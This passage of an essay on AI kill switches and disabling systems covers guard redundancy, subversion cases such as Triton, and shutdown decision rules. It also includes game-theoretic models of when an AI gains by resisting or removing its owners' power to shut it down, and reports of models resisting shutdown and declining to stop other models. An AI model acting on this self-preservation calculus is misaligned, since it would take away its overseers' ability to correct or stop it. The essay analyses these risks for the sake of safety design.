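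Sagan uses aircraft engines to introduce the danger of traitors. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying if the others fail, but it can also explode and destroy them. In a passage that Farnam Street quotes, Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures are destructive in this way. Suppose each engine also has a 10% chance of failing on a flight. That is far too high for real engines, but it makes the pattern easy to see. The aircraft is lost if any engine fails destructively or if all of them fail.

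| Engines | Chance of losing the aircraft |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 8.2% |
| 3 | 11.5% |
| 4 | 15.1% |

A second engine helps, but a third and fourth make things worse. Sagan reports that Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

A traitor among the guards is like the exploding engine, because one traitor can undo the work of all the other guards. If each guard independently has a 1% chance of being a traitor, the chance of having at least one rises quickly with the number of guards.

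| Guards | Chance of at least one traitor | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 1.7% |

But a single traitor may do less damage in a larger force. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replies to Sagan with the example of three attackers who have an ally among the guards. With five guards, the fight becomes four against four, but with 20 it is 19 against four. A larger force also has enough people for a two-person rule, which forbids anyone to do a critical task alone. By the figures above, 20 guards under this rule have at most a 1.7% chance of including the two traitors an attacker would need, while five guards without it have a 4.9% chance of including the one traitor needed.

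Traitors sometimes work together, though. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan describe how two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's guards, one who had served for years and one recently added, conspired to assassinate her in 1984. About 10% of the crimes in one database they cite involved a conspiracy of insiders. Honest people can also fail together. In 2004, thieves robbed a bank in Northern Ireland by kidnapping the families of the two managers who had to work together to open its vault.

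Guards committed 41% of the insider thefts in another database, which covers guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. This confirms that guards are a source of danger, but it doesn't show that hiring more of them leads to more theft. Testing this would require comparing sites with different numbers of guards.

### Guards who rely on one another

Sagan's second worry is that people become less careful when they expect others to catch a problem. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. Someone had apparently installed switches upside down, and reviews by more than 100 people had missed it. Something similar happened before an army officer killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. Bunn and Sagan report that two offices of a counterterrorism task force each wrongly believed that the other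 was monitoring the officer's messages to a known extremist.

*Redundancy and Reliability*, an economic model of teams, shows why this can happen even if everyone is rational. A guard's care matters only when all the others have failed. With two colleagues who each miss one problem in ten, it matters for one problem in 100, so the guard has less reason to make an effort. The size of this effect depends on how much effort it takes to be more careful. If halving one's failure rate always takes the same extra effort, the lost care exactly cancels the benefit of the extra people, and a team of ten misses as many problems as one person working alone.

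In Sagan's own, harsher illustration, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn keeps the 75% starting point but has each new guard reduce the others' effectiveness by a proportion of their remaining effectiveness. If each guard is effective with probability e, the chance that at least one of n guards succeeds is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, which gives these results.

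| Guards | Sagan: minus 15 points each | Bunn: minus 15% each | Bunn: minus 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's rule, two guards are best and six are worthless, whereas under Bunn's, extra guards do little harm or keep helping. Bunn's rule seems more plausible, because many sites employ far more than six guards and their managers evidently don't find them useless. Bunn also argues that guards can become more effective in larger numbers. Some guards at US nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, but might fight if there were more of them. However, there was no public data on how strong any of these effects were.

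### Overconfidence and the evidence

The third danger is that people take more risks because they have a backup. Sagan sees this in the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Each joint in its boosters had two rubber seals, and engineers worried that cold weather would affect the first. According to the passage in Farnam Street, four senior managers at the company that made the boosters dropped their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The cold made both seals less resilient, and the shuttle was destroyed. This is one of several explanations. The official inquiry gave more weight to pressure to launch, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave more to routines that had made such risks seem normal.

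Overconfidence can also lead people to disbelieve an alarm. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. According to Downer, the aviation industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. The engines later restarted, and the aircraft landed safely. If a company believed that its AI monitors could never all fail, its staff might likewise dismiss evidence that they had.

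Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation. As managers hired more guards, security improved at first, then declined because the managers hired faster than they could screen and supervise the newcomers. Carelessness made this worse. Overconfidence did not cause a decline by itself but left the system more exposed to traitors. Because Ghaffarzadegan built the assumptions into the simulation, it shows that Sagan's reasoning is consistent but not that real guards behave this way. It still suggests that a company should expand its ability to check its guards before adding more of them.

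Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argues that Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls. In CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), a recording of a panel at Stanford University, Sagan described the exchange with Bunn as theoretical and said it had made them both realise that they lacked good empirical work. The debate gives no reason to avoid a second guard, but it does give reasons to doubt that a tenth will help.

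### AI guarding AI

In 2016 Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist, and Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, proposed a second layer of AI programs to oversee the AI that does the work. These "AI guardians" would check whether an AI had strayed too far from its programmers' guidelines and bring it back if it had. The Etzionis didn't want the guardians to be too strict, because an AI that learns from experience needs some freedom.

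An AI guardian is useful because people can't read everything that thousands of agents do. But a guardian that follows an AI's reasoning has to match it in judgement, and the regress argument is strongest against that kind of guardian. Tests have found that AI monitors miss some misbehaviour and that some models tend to avoid shutting down other models. A company doesn't have to rely on a model for the shutdown if the guardian only raises the alarm and a simple device or a person has the power to stop the AI.

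In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different kind of guard called Scientist AI. It would be highly intelligent but not an agent, meaning it would have no goals of its own and would not act in the world. One part would form theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. As a guard, it would estimate the chance that an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm, and a surrounding program would block the action if the chance was too high.

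Scientist AI is a clever reply to the regress because it would match the agent in intelligence without sharing its motives, so it should have no reason to help the agent escape or to seek power itself. But it could share a false belief with the agent and mistakenly approve a harmful action. Developers would also have to make sure that training had not accidentally given it goals, and somebody would have to check that.

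The guard's threshold also has to account for small risks adding up over many actions. If the guard let through every action with less than a one in 10,000 chance of causing harm, agents working at the pace of the July attack on Hugging Face could always stay just below that limit and still cause harm about once every three days. The guard would have to judge the actions together, but an agent's plan is much harder to judge than a single step.

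Sagan's warnings apply to AI monitors in a slightly different form. Copying a monitor costs little, so a company may be tempted to run dozens, but all of them would share the same flaws. It's unclear whether AI monitors become careless when they expect others to check, but the staff who work with them may well. Managers may give an agent more access because a monitor is watching it, which could offset the safety the monitor added. Norman adds that the most dedicated workers will defeat any safeguard that keeps them from doing their jobs. If a monitor keeps stopping useful work, engineers with a deadline have a strong reason to switch it off.

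Bunn also points out that calling a guard force 90% effective means little without naming the attackers it has to beat. US nuclear regulators therefore specify a "design basis threat", the number and abilities of the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat, and they raised it in 2003. An AI company could likewise state which abilities its disabling system must withstand. It would need to revise that statement with every new model, since the existing system may not be adequate for the new one.

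### Where the regress can end

A company has to stop adding guards somewhere, and each place it might stop leaves something unguarded.

| End point | What it relies on | What it leaves unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| Physical cut-off | A switch that makes no judgements | The decision to use it, and copies of the AI elsewhere |
| Verified simple device | A proof that the device follows its rules | Harm that the rules don't describe, and faulty sensors |
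| Mutual checks | Guards with different weaknesses and a reason to report one another | Collusion, coercion and shared mistakes |
| Regular testing | Trials that resemble a real emergency | Situations the testers didn't think of, and faults that arise after the last test |
| People | Staff with their own information and authority | Slow reactions, errors and reliance on the AI |

A physical cut-off is the best final step in disabling an AI, because it is much easier to check than the AI itself. A technician who knows nothing about AI can open the breaker and see whether the machines lose power. Whoever checks the technician only has to confirm that the test took place. When each check is simpler than the one before, the chain of checks ends after two or three steps. This works only if the breaker is tested regularly, since otherwise nobody would notice that it had stuck.

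The chain of checks is harder to end for detection. A verified device can catch only the harm that it can measure. For the rest, a company needs monitors that exercise judgement. It can't make these monitors trivial to check, so it has to rely on mutual checks and on fallible people. None of these checks removes the need for further checking, so the company ends the chain by accepting the remaining risk.

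Testing can at least reveal how large that risk is. At US nuclear sites, mock attackers try to break in while both sides carry harmless weapons similar to those in laser tag. The guards know when the exercise is happening, so it isn't fully realistic, and an AI monitor may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Bunn still considers the nuclear exercises enormously valuable because they uncover weaknesses that the sites can fix. He wants teams independent of the guards to design exercises that look for carelessness, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they are careless. An AI company would likewise need people outside the stop team to choose what to test and report the results to someone who can replace the team.

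## Whether a disabling system invites subversion

The bodyguards who killed Indira Gandhi used the access their job gave them. An outsider, an insider or the AI itself could likewise subvert a disabling system by turning it against the organisation that owns it. Subversion covers four different dangers.

| Danger | What the attacker achieves | Compared with having no disabling system |
|---|---|---|
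| Capture | Decides when the AI stops and when it may run | Worse, because the attacker gains a new hold over the AI |
| Blocking | Keeps the system from acting | About the same, unless people took more risks because they trusted it |
| False triggering | Stops a healthy AI | Worse, because users lose a service for no reason |
| Theft of tools | Takes software or credentials to use elsewhere | Worse, mostly for other people |

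Blocking is the weakest reason not to build a disabling system, although it sounds the most alarming. If an AI blocks the system, the company is roughly where it would have been without one. Capture, false triggering and theft are stronger reasons because they do harm that would be impossible without the system.

### The argument against having one

Whoever controls a disabling system has a power that the AI cannot resist, so outsiders, insiders or the AI may try to take control of it. The owner cannot guard the disabling system any better than it guards the AI, so the system may add more risk than it removes.

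Many disabling systems are less powerful than the first step implies. A switch for one rack of servers gives very little power to whoever holds it. But an owner who fears losing control will want the system to reach every copy of the AI, which also makes the system more useful to an attacker.

Most thieves would gain more by taking over an AI than by capturing its power switch, because the switch wouldn't let them read the company's data, copy its model or tell the AI what to do. But someone who only wants to switch the AI off can still do great harm. An extortionist could threaten to halt a hospital group's AI during an epidemic, and an enemy could halt an army's AI an hour before attacking. Nvidia objected to kill switches in chips, and the Strategic Air Command objected to destroying missiles in flight, because they feared this kind of misuse.

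It's also unclear how many attackers would target the disabling system. Someone who only wants to interrupt an AI service may find it easier to attack its network connection or electricity supply. The disabling system is more attractive to people who already have access to it, which makes insiders a particular concern.

The weakest step in the argument, when applied to a hand-operated breaker, is the claim that owners can't guard the disabling system any better than they can guard the AI. An AI usually has to accept requests from strangers and connect to other computers, whereas a breaker can sit in a locked room with no network connection. The claim is more plausible when the disabling system is software, especially if it shares a login service with the AI.

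Whether a disabling system is worth the risk of subversion depends on numbers that nobody has, but invented ones can illustrate the tradeoff. Suppose an AI would need stopping once in 100 years, its disabling system would work nine times out of ten, and intruders would trigger it falsely once in ten years. The system would then prevent 0.009 emergencies a year and cause 0.1 needless halts, so it is worth having if an emergency would do more than about 11 times as much harm as a needless halt. That is easy to believe of a research agent with access to a company's servers, because halting it would lose a few days of work, but it is less obvious for an AI that assigns hospital beds.

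Sharing a switch makes the comparison worse, since a single break-in could then halt the AI of every company that relied on it.

### Triton

Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia, suffered the best-known attack on an industrial disabling system. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment of a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute. The programmer and others allegedly broke into a foreign refinery's systems between May and September 2017 and installed malware, which researchers named Triton, on its safety system. They had allegedly designed Triton to keep the safety system from working while everything appeared normal. Instead it caused a fault, and the safety system shut the refinery down twice. The allegations about who did this and why remain unproved.

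The attackers wanted to block the safety system but falsely triggered it instead. The first shutdown, in June, could have exposed them. According to E&E News, specialists from Schneider Electric, which made the safety system, ran tests at the plant and took the controller back to their laboratory, but found nothing very unusual. The plant restarted and ran until the second shutdown in August. Engineers searched more widely only after that, and found suspicious traffic between the office network and workstations that the plant normally kept isolated from it.

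Salem's staff had also restarted their reactor without noticing that its breakers had failed, and OpenAI resumed its tests in July 2026 after an outage its own agents had caused. An unexplained trip may be the only sign that someone has interfered with a disabling system. If the owner treats it as a nuisance and restarts, the intruder can try again.

Julian Gutmanis, a consultant the plant hired, had to work there after it restarted. WaterISAC's *Inside Triton, the World's “Most Murderous” Malware* (2019) reports that he found the experience nerve-racking. People at such a plant face the usual dangers of heat, pressure and toxic gas, but can no longer assume that the safety system will protect them.

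Triton supports part of the argument against disabling systems. If the indictment is right, attackers working for a government thought a safety system was worth attacking and got into it. But the danger of an explosion or gas leak came from the refinery itself. The safety system added two needless shutdowns and some misplaced trust. Without it, the attackers would have had one less obstacle, and no emergency shutdown would have revealed them.

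### Interception systems and stolen tools

Telephone companies' interception systems, which police use to listen to calls when the law allows it, are a better example of capture. In the Greek wiretapping affair of 2004 and 2005, and in the intrusions by the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon, people without that legal authority gained access to these systems. They would have had less to misuse at a company that had never built one.

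Unlike an intruder in an interception system, who can keep collecting secrets until someone notices, a thief who uses a disabling system reveals the theft at once because the AI stops. The owner can then repair the system and restart the AI. The thief's best plan may therefore be to wait until a halt would do the most damage, so the owner should check who has access even while the AI is running normally.

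Theft of tools is a danger mainly for organisations that keep software for breaking into computers, since a circuit breaker contains nothing that a thief could use against someone else. In 2020 thieves stole the red-team tools that FireEye, an American security company, used to test its customers' defences. In the WannaCry outbreak of 2017, attackers used leaked US government tools to lock people's files and demand payment. An AI company that kept similar tools for retaking machines from a runaway AI would have to protect them just as carefully. If it noticed a theft, it could warn others how to recognise the tools, but only after admitting that it had them.

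Building a kill switch into digital vermin doesn't rule out subversion either. Vermeer warns that a runaway AI might find the switch and use it.

These cases don't show how common subversion is. Safety systems that go 30 years without being attacked don't make the news, but an attack on a refinery does. *Triton (2017)*, from the NATO-associated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, calls Triton the first attack to target this kind of safety device. Plants had been using such devices for decades, so known attacks are rare. But Triton was discovered because it malfunctioned. An attack that worked as planned could stay hidden until an emergency, so the number of known cases is a minimum. Also, none of these safety systems had to withstand the machine it was guarding.

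### The off-switch game

Unlike a refinery, an AI that pursues a goal may have a reason to resist its shutdown system, because it usually can't reach the goal while it is off. This reason doesn't require any fear of death or survival instinct. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues examined when such an AI would leave its off-switch alone.

Their model has a person and a robot. The robot wants to do whatever is best for the person but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the person is U, which could be positive or negative. It can act at once and bypass the switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. Switching off is worth zero. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other choices, is

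Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over everything the robot considers possible, and π(U) is the chance that the person lets the action go ahead.

If the person always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only when it does good. Waiting therefore never leaves the robot worse off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would do good or harm, because the person's decision gives the robot information it lacked.

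For example, suppose an action is worth 10 if it is good for the person and −10 if it is bad.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the person never errs | Value of waiting if the person errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If the person judging the robot's action never errs, waiting for their decision is at least as good as acting in every case. If the person errs one time in ten, the robot should wait only if its own chance of being wrong is more than one in ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it has to do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off-switch.

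Designers can make an AI too unsure of itself to pick useful actions to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Adding more uncertainty made it less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose between, which is very large for capable AIs.

The result also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot that could learn about U in some other way might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. And the model covers a single decision, whereas a deployed AI makes thousands.

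Later work has relaxed some of the original mathematical assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the robot has and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. It describes the specific probability distributions used in the original as typically unrealistic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the problem as a game in which each side's moves can reveal what it knows. It also addresses the same weakness, that a robot has less reason to defer to an irrational person when it is too certain of what that person wants.

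Subversion by outsiders makes this weakness worse. A robot has reason to leave the switch alone because a press is evidence that its action was bad. If an intruder might be pressing the switch, that evidence is weaker, much as it is when the person pressing it makes mistakes. An owner who lets intruders reach the switch therefore weakens even a well-meaning AI's reason to obey it.

The off-switch game's largest assumption is that the robot wants what is good for the person. An AI that has a different goal, and no doubt about that goal, gains nothing by waiting for a human decision. The game suggests how to build an AI that would not subvert its disabling system, but the owner most needs that system when the attempt to build such an AI has failed.

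### Whether the threat of shutdown makes an AI act first

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider an AI that can plan, has different goals from its owner, and is powerful enough to have some chance of winning a conflict with people. Under present law the AI is property, so its owner may delete or retrain it at any time. The AI can foresee that its owner will have a strong reason to do so, since an AI that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80%.

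They model the situation as a game between people and AI. An attack is anything one side does that keeps the other from pursuing its goals, so shutting down the AI counts as an attack by people. The payoffs are illustrative, and only their order matters.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

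Whatever people do, the AI does better by attacking (1,000 instead of 0 if they attack, 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't). The same is true of people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects to lose everything.

Salib and Goldstein think a promise not to shut the AI down would be fragile. Suppose people keep the AI working for them but treat it a little better, which amounts to sharing the 5,000 they would otherwise take. The AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to fighting, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. A total of 5,000 can be divided to satisfy both sides, but a total of 3,999 could not. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, since people could break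 it whenever that became profitable.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Trade makes both humans and AIs richer, and each side would lose future trade by destroying the other. Even then, both sides might attack if each expects the other to. They also accept that an AI could use its wealth to become too powerful to need people, and suggest legal duties to prevent this, such as a ban on AIs improving their own abilities without human oversight.

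There is little evidence that an AI would act first, beyond some tests in which models resisted shutdown or attempts to change their goals. The 2023 story of a US military drone that attacked its own operator for interfering with its mission described a thought experiment, so it is not evidence. The story illustrates Salib and Goldstein's reasoning, which is probably why so many people found it believable.

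### How much the AI would gain

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, puts numbers on the AI's choice. The AI earns a reward of r at each step while it runs, and values each later step at γ times the one before. If it cooperates, people shut it down for good with probability p at each step. If it removes their power to do so, it pays a cost C once and then runs forever. Its gain from removing the threat is

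Δ = γr/(1 − γ) − C − r/(1 − γ(1 − p))

With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, running free is worth 99 to the AI and cooperating is worth about 50. The AI gains by removing the threat if it loses less than about 49 in doing so.

| Chance of shutdown at each step | Value of cooperating | Highest cost at which removing the threat pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | It never pays |
| 0.001 | 91 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 49 |
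| 0.1 | 9 | 90 |

An AI that cares little about the future has much less to gain from removing the threat. At γ = 0.5 and p = 0.01, doing so would not be worthwhile even if it took no effort or resources. It also would not be worthwhile for an AI that cared enough about people to count harming them as a very large loss.

Saklakov assumes that the AI always succeeds if it tries. Suppose instead that it succeeds half the time and people shut it down permanently if it fails. The attempt is then worth 99/2 = 49.5 before costs, which is less than the 50 it would get by cooperating. A disabling system that defeats the AI half the time would deter it in this example.

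The threat of shutdown that gives an AI a reason to escape is therefore partly separate from the system that would stop it. The variable p describes how often people shut down a cooperating AI, while the disabling system determines how likely an escape attempt is to fail. An organisation can make escape very unlikely without often shutting down an AI that behaves well. The danger arises when an owner shuts AIs down freely and relies on a system that an AI could easily disable first.

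Salib and Goldstein themselves say that an off-switch that worked only some of the time would help keep conflict unattractive to an AI. They argue against relying on the threat alone. Their argument also applies only to AIs of middling power, since people can turn off weaker ones and nothing would restrain much stronger ones. They put today's systems in the weak group, which is harder to defend since the July 2026 incident at OpenAI.

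### Objections to the argument for acting first

Salib and Goldstein's model treats all people as one player and all AIs as another, and they acknowledge that other payoffs would produce a different game. For example, if mutual attack were worse for the AI than giving in, the AI would sometimes do better to give in. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues from the economics of government that, under surprisingly weak conditions, a superintelligent AI that wanted to acquire as much as possible would stop short of taking everything. A ruler who takes a share of all that people produce gains from letting them prosper. But an AI could let people prosper and still disable its off-switch, so the argument gives more reason to expect that people would survive than that they would keep control.

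Deterrence also depends on what the AI believes. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) argues that conflict is especially likely because AI abilities are hard to measure and neither side can easily commit to keeping a bargain. An AI can't prepare for a disabling system it doesn't know about, but such a system doesn't deter it either. The owner might do best to disclose that the system exists but keep its details secret.

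*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes going much further than contracts by giving an AI inalienable ownership of its weights and of the computing power it needs to exist. A company could then hardly keep a disabling system. The paper predicts that AIs would stay loyal partly because they would need protection from one another, so the other AIs would join people in suppressing any AI that tried to seize power. But the AIs may be copies of one model, with the same goals and blind spots, which would make them less likely to oppose one another.

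Alexander and Simon think that an AI could have rights and still have an off-switch. US law already lets the state quarantine people, detain them before trial or commit them to hospital, subject to fair procedures, and they argue that it could let the state reversibly suspend an AI on similar terms. They add that an AI with rights may be more willing to cooperate, and that stopping a cooperative AI is safer than stopping a hostile one, even if only the cooperative AI is protected by legal procedures.

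Saklakov's model shows why reversible shutdowns could reduce an AI's incentive to subvert them. Suppose that each shutdown lasted only ten steps and the AI then resumed unchanged. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, cooperating would be worth about 91 instead of 50. The AI would gain by removing the threat of shutdown only if it lost less than about 8 by doing so, instead of 49. An organisation that regularly suspended and restarted its AI would give it some reason to expect to resume unchanged, and would also test the disabling system.

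But this works only if the AI expects to be restarted with the same goals. An owner who stops an AI because its goals are dangerous will want to change them before restarting it. For an AI that cares only about its present goals, being restarted with different ones is little better than deletion.

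## Who decides to use it, and when

Someone has to decide when to use a disabling system, however well the organisation protects it. Mark Nitzberg told Hall that people may have to decide before they have all the information.

### How sure people need to be

Suppose that the AI has failed with probability p. A needless shutdown would cost C, a failure that nobody stops would cost L, and the disabling system works with probability e. Leaving the AI running has an expected cost of pL. Trying to stop it costs C if nothing was wrong, and L if something was wrong and the system didn't work, so the expected cost is

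(1 − p)C + p(1 − e)L

This is lower than pL when

p > C/(C + eL)

With C at $10 million and L at $1 billion, the threshold for a disabling system that always works is 10/1,010, or about 1%, so people should stop the AI even if they are 98% sure that it is fine. If the system works only half the time, the threshold rises to 10/510, or about 2%, because an attempt to stop the AI is less likely to succeed.

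| Cost of a needless shutdown | Cost of an unstopped failure | Threshold if the system always works | Threshold if it works half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| $10 million | $1 billion | 1% | 2% |
| $100 million | $1 billion | 9% | 17% |
| $100 million | $100 million | 50% | 67% |

The harm from a needless shutdown is the easiest of these figures for an organisation to change. If it can pause one agent for an hour and then resume it, it can act on much weaker evidence than if it has to take down a whole service.

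The rule is less useful for the worst disasters. If L stands for human extinction, almost any suspicion justifies a shutdown, and since there is always some suspicion, the rule would justify a shutdown at almost any time.

### Most alarms may be false

People usually estimate p from an alarm, and it is easy to trust an alarm too much. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of failures and gives one false alarm every 1,000 days, while a real failure happens about once in 100,000 days, or 274 years. Over those 100,000 days, we would expect about 100 false alarms and 0.99 real ones. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore

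0.99/(0.99 + 100) ≈ 1%

This is the base-rate problem. When failures are rare, even a very good monitor produces mostly false alarms.

In the example above, a 1% chance that an alarm is real is almost exactly the threshold for using a system that always works. Shutting down at every alarm would mean about 100 needless shutdowns for each failure prevented. At $10 million each, they would cost about as much as the $1 billion failure. If the system worked only half the time, it would be better to ignore the alarm unless there was other evidence of a failure.

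| A real failure happens once in | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 100,000 days | 1% |
| 10,000 days | 9% |
| 1,000 days | 50% |
| 100 days | 91% |

Nobody knows which row describes today's AI agents. The incidents of 2026 make the first row look much too optimistic for agents in cybersecurity tests, so staff should take alarms about those agents more seriously than the textbook example suggests.

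A second check can help a great deal. If it clears 99 of the 100 false alarms and confirms 99% of the real ones, about half of the remaining alarms are real. But this works only if the check doesn't make the same mistakes as the monitor. The check also takes time, and OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Thirty minutes would have been too long for Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, to wait before shutting down its automated trading system. On August 1, 2012, the system malfunctioned and lost over $400 million in about 45 minutes. It was not an AI in today's sense, but the people in charge of it also had to decide whether and when to shut it down.

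The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later found that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. When the market opened, that server ran an old function that kept sending orders because it could not detect that they had already gone through. The system made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Before trading began, it had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but Knight had not set these up as alerts and nobody acted on them.

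Staff then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers malfunction too. According to the SEC, Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident. The firm was losing roughly $10 million a minute, so each minute spent looking for the fault cost as much as the needless shutdown in the example above.

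US law already required brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above preset limits, under the broker's own "direct and exclusive control". The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under that rule, which is still in force. The European Union went further in 2018 by requiring firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders. Their compliance staff, who are separate from the traders, must have access to it or be able at any time to reach someone who does.

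These rules are probably the closest thing in force to a compulsory kill switch for software. They were easier to write than a rule for AI would be, because a limit on orders can be stated as a number and cancelling an unfilled order costs little.

### CrowdStrike's update

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers from attack. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed about 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and some hospitals postponed operations. Nobody had decided to stop these computers, but the protective software had so much access to them that a mistake in it could disable them.

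CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could not restart properly, and technicians had to repair them one at a time. The cost of a needless shutdown therefore depends on how many machines stop and how hard they are to restart. Parametrix, an insurance company, put the losses of the largest US companies at $5.4 billion. If a needless shutdown cost that much and an unstopped failure cost $1 billion, stopping the AI would be worthwhile only if people were at least 84% sure of the failure.

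The update passed CrowdStrike's automatic checks because of a bug in them, then went to all the affected customers at once. The company now releases such updates in stages. An organisation could similarly limit an automatic AI shutdown by letting it stop only a few agents at a time unless a person approves more.

### Four candidates

| Who gives the order | Main strength | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
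| The AI's own team | Knows the system and is already watching it | Tries to repair the AI instead of stopping it, or protects its own project |
| A separate office | Has less to lose from a shutdown | Takes longer to understand the problem, or relies on the team's account |
| An automatic trigger | Acts in seconds | Applies its rule to a case that nobody foresaw |
| A government | Answers for harm to the public | Learns of the problem late, or stops the AI for political reasons |

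The Knight staff who made the trouble worse knew the system. They also had an ordinary reason to try a repair first, because stopping the system would have halted the firm's business.

Vermeer thinks this problem goes beyond any one team. He told Hall that companies' incentives are "just not aligned" with using a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown disrupts operations and weakens a company's competitive position. Suppose a company pays the full $10 million for a needless shutdown but only a tenth of the $1 billion cost of a failure, because the rest falls on other people. Under the decision rule, its threshold for shutting down is then 10/(10 + 100), or about 9%. If the chance of a failure were 5%, the company would do better by leaving the AI running, although society as a whole would be better off if the company shut it down.

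An official might make the opposite mistake and order shutdowns far too readily. If a government bore only a tenth of the losses from a needless shutdown but took all the blame for a disaster, it would order a shutdown when the chance of disaster was only about 0.1%. In June 2026, the US order about foreign users of Anthropic's models led the company to cut off every customer.

A separate office inside the company is a sensible compromise, but only if its staff don't lose pay or promotions for stopping a profitable AI. The office also needs rules that the company agreed to before an emergency. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work.

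An organisation can use more than one of the four. It could let an automatic trigger pause individual agents, let either the AI's team or the separate office stop the whole service, and let only the office restart it. This would cause more unwanted pauses, just as a reactor has more unwanted trips when either of two channels can trip it, but that is acceptable if the pauses are short.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

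Frazier warned in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (October 2026) that it was dangerously unclear who would trigger the kill switches lawmakers want, what the switches would shut off and when using them would be justified. The main federal bill answers some of these questions. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Lieu argued that the bill was needed because AI now takes actions as well as answering questions, and can go rogue or resist human intervention.

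The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have the Secretary of Homeland Security require certain companies to maintain four capabilities:

- stopping a model from running
- ending users' access to it
- suspending particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shutting the system down

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing the AI or moving work that depends on it to a backup.

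The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. The company must offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A covered incident is any of the following, if it happens outside structured testing:

- the AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
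- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Under the bill, a company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary could determine that an incident had occurred and order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to keep the model's weights and records, warn users and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then have to carry out the last of the five steps, verifying compliance, for example by inspecting the site.

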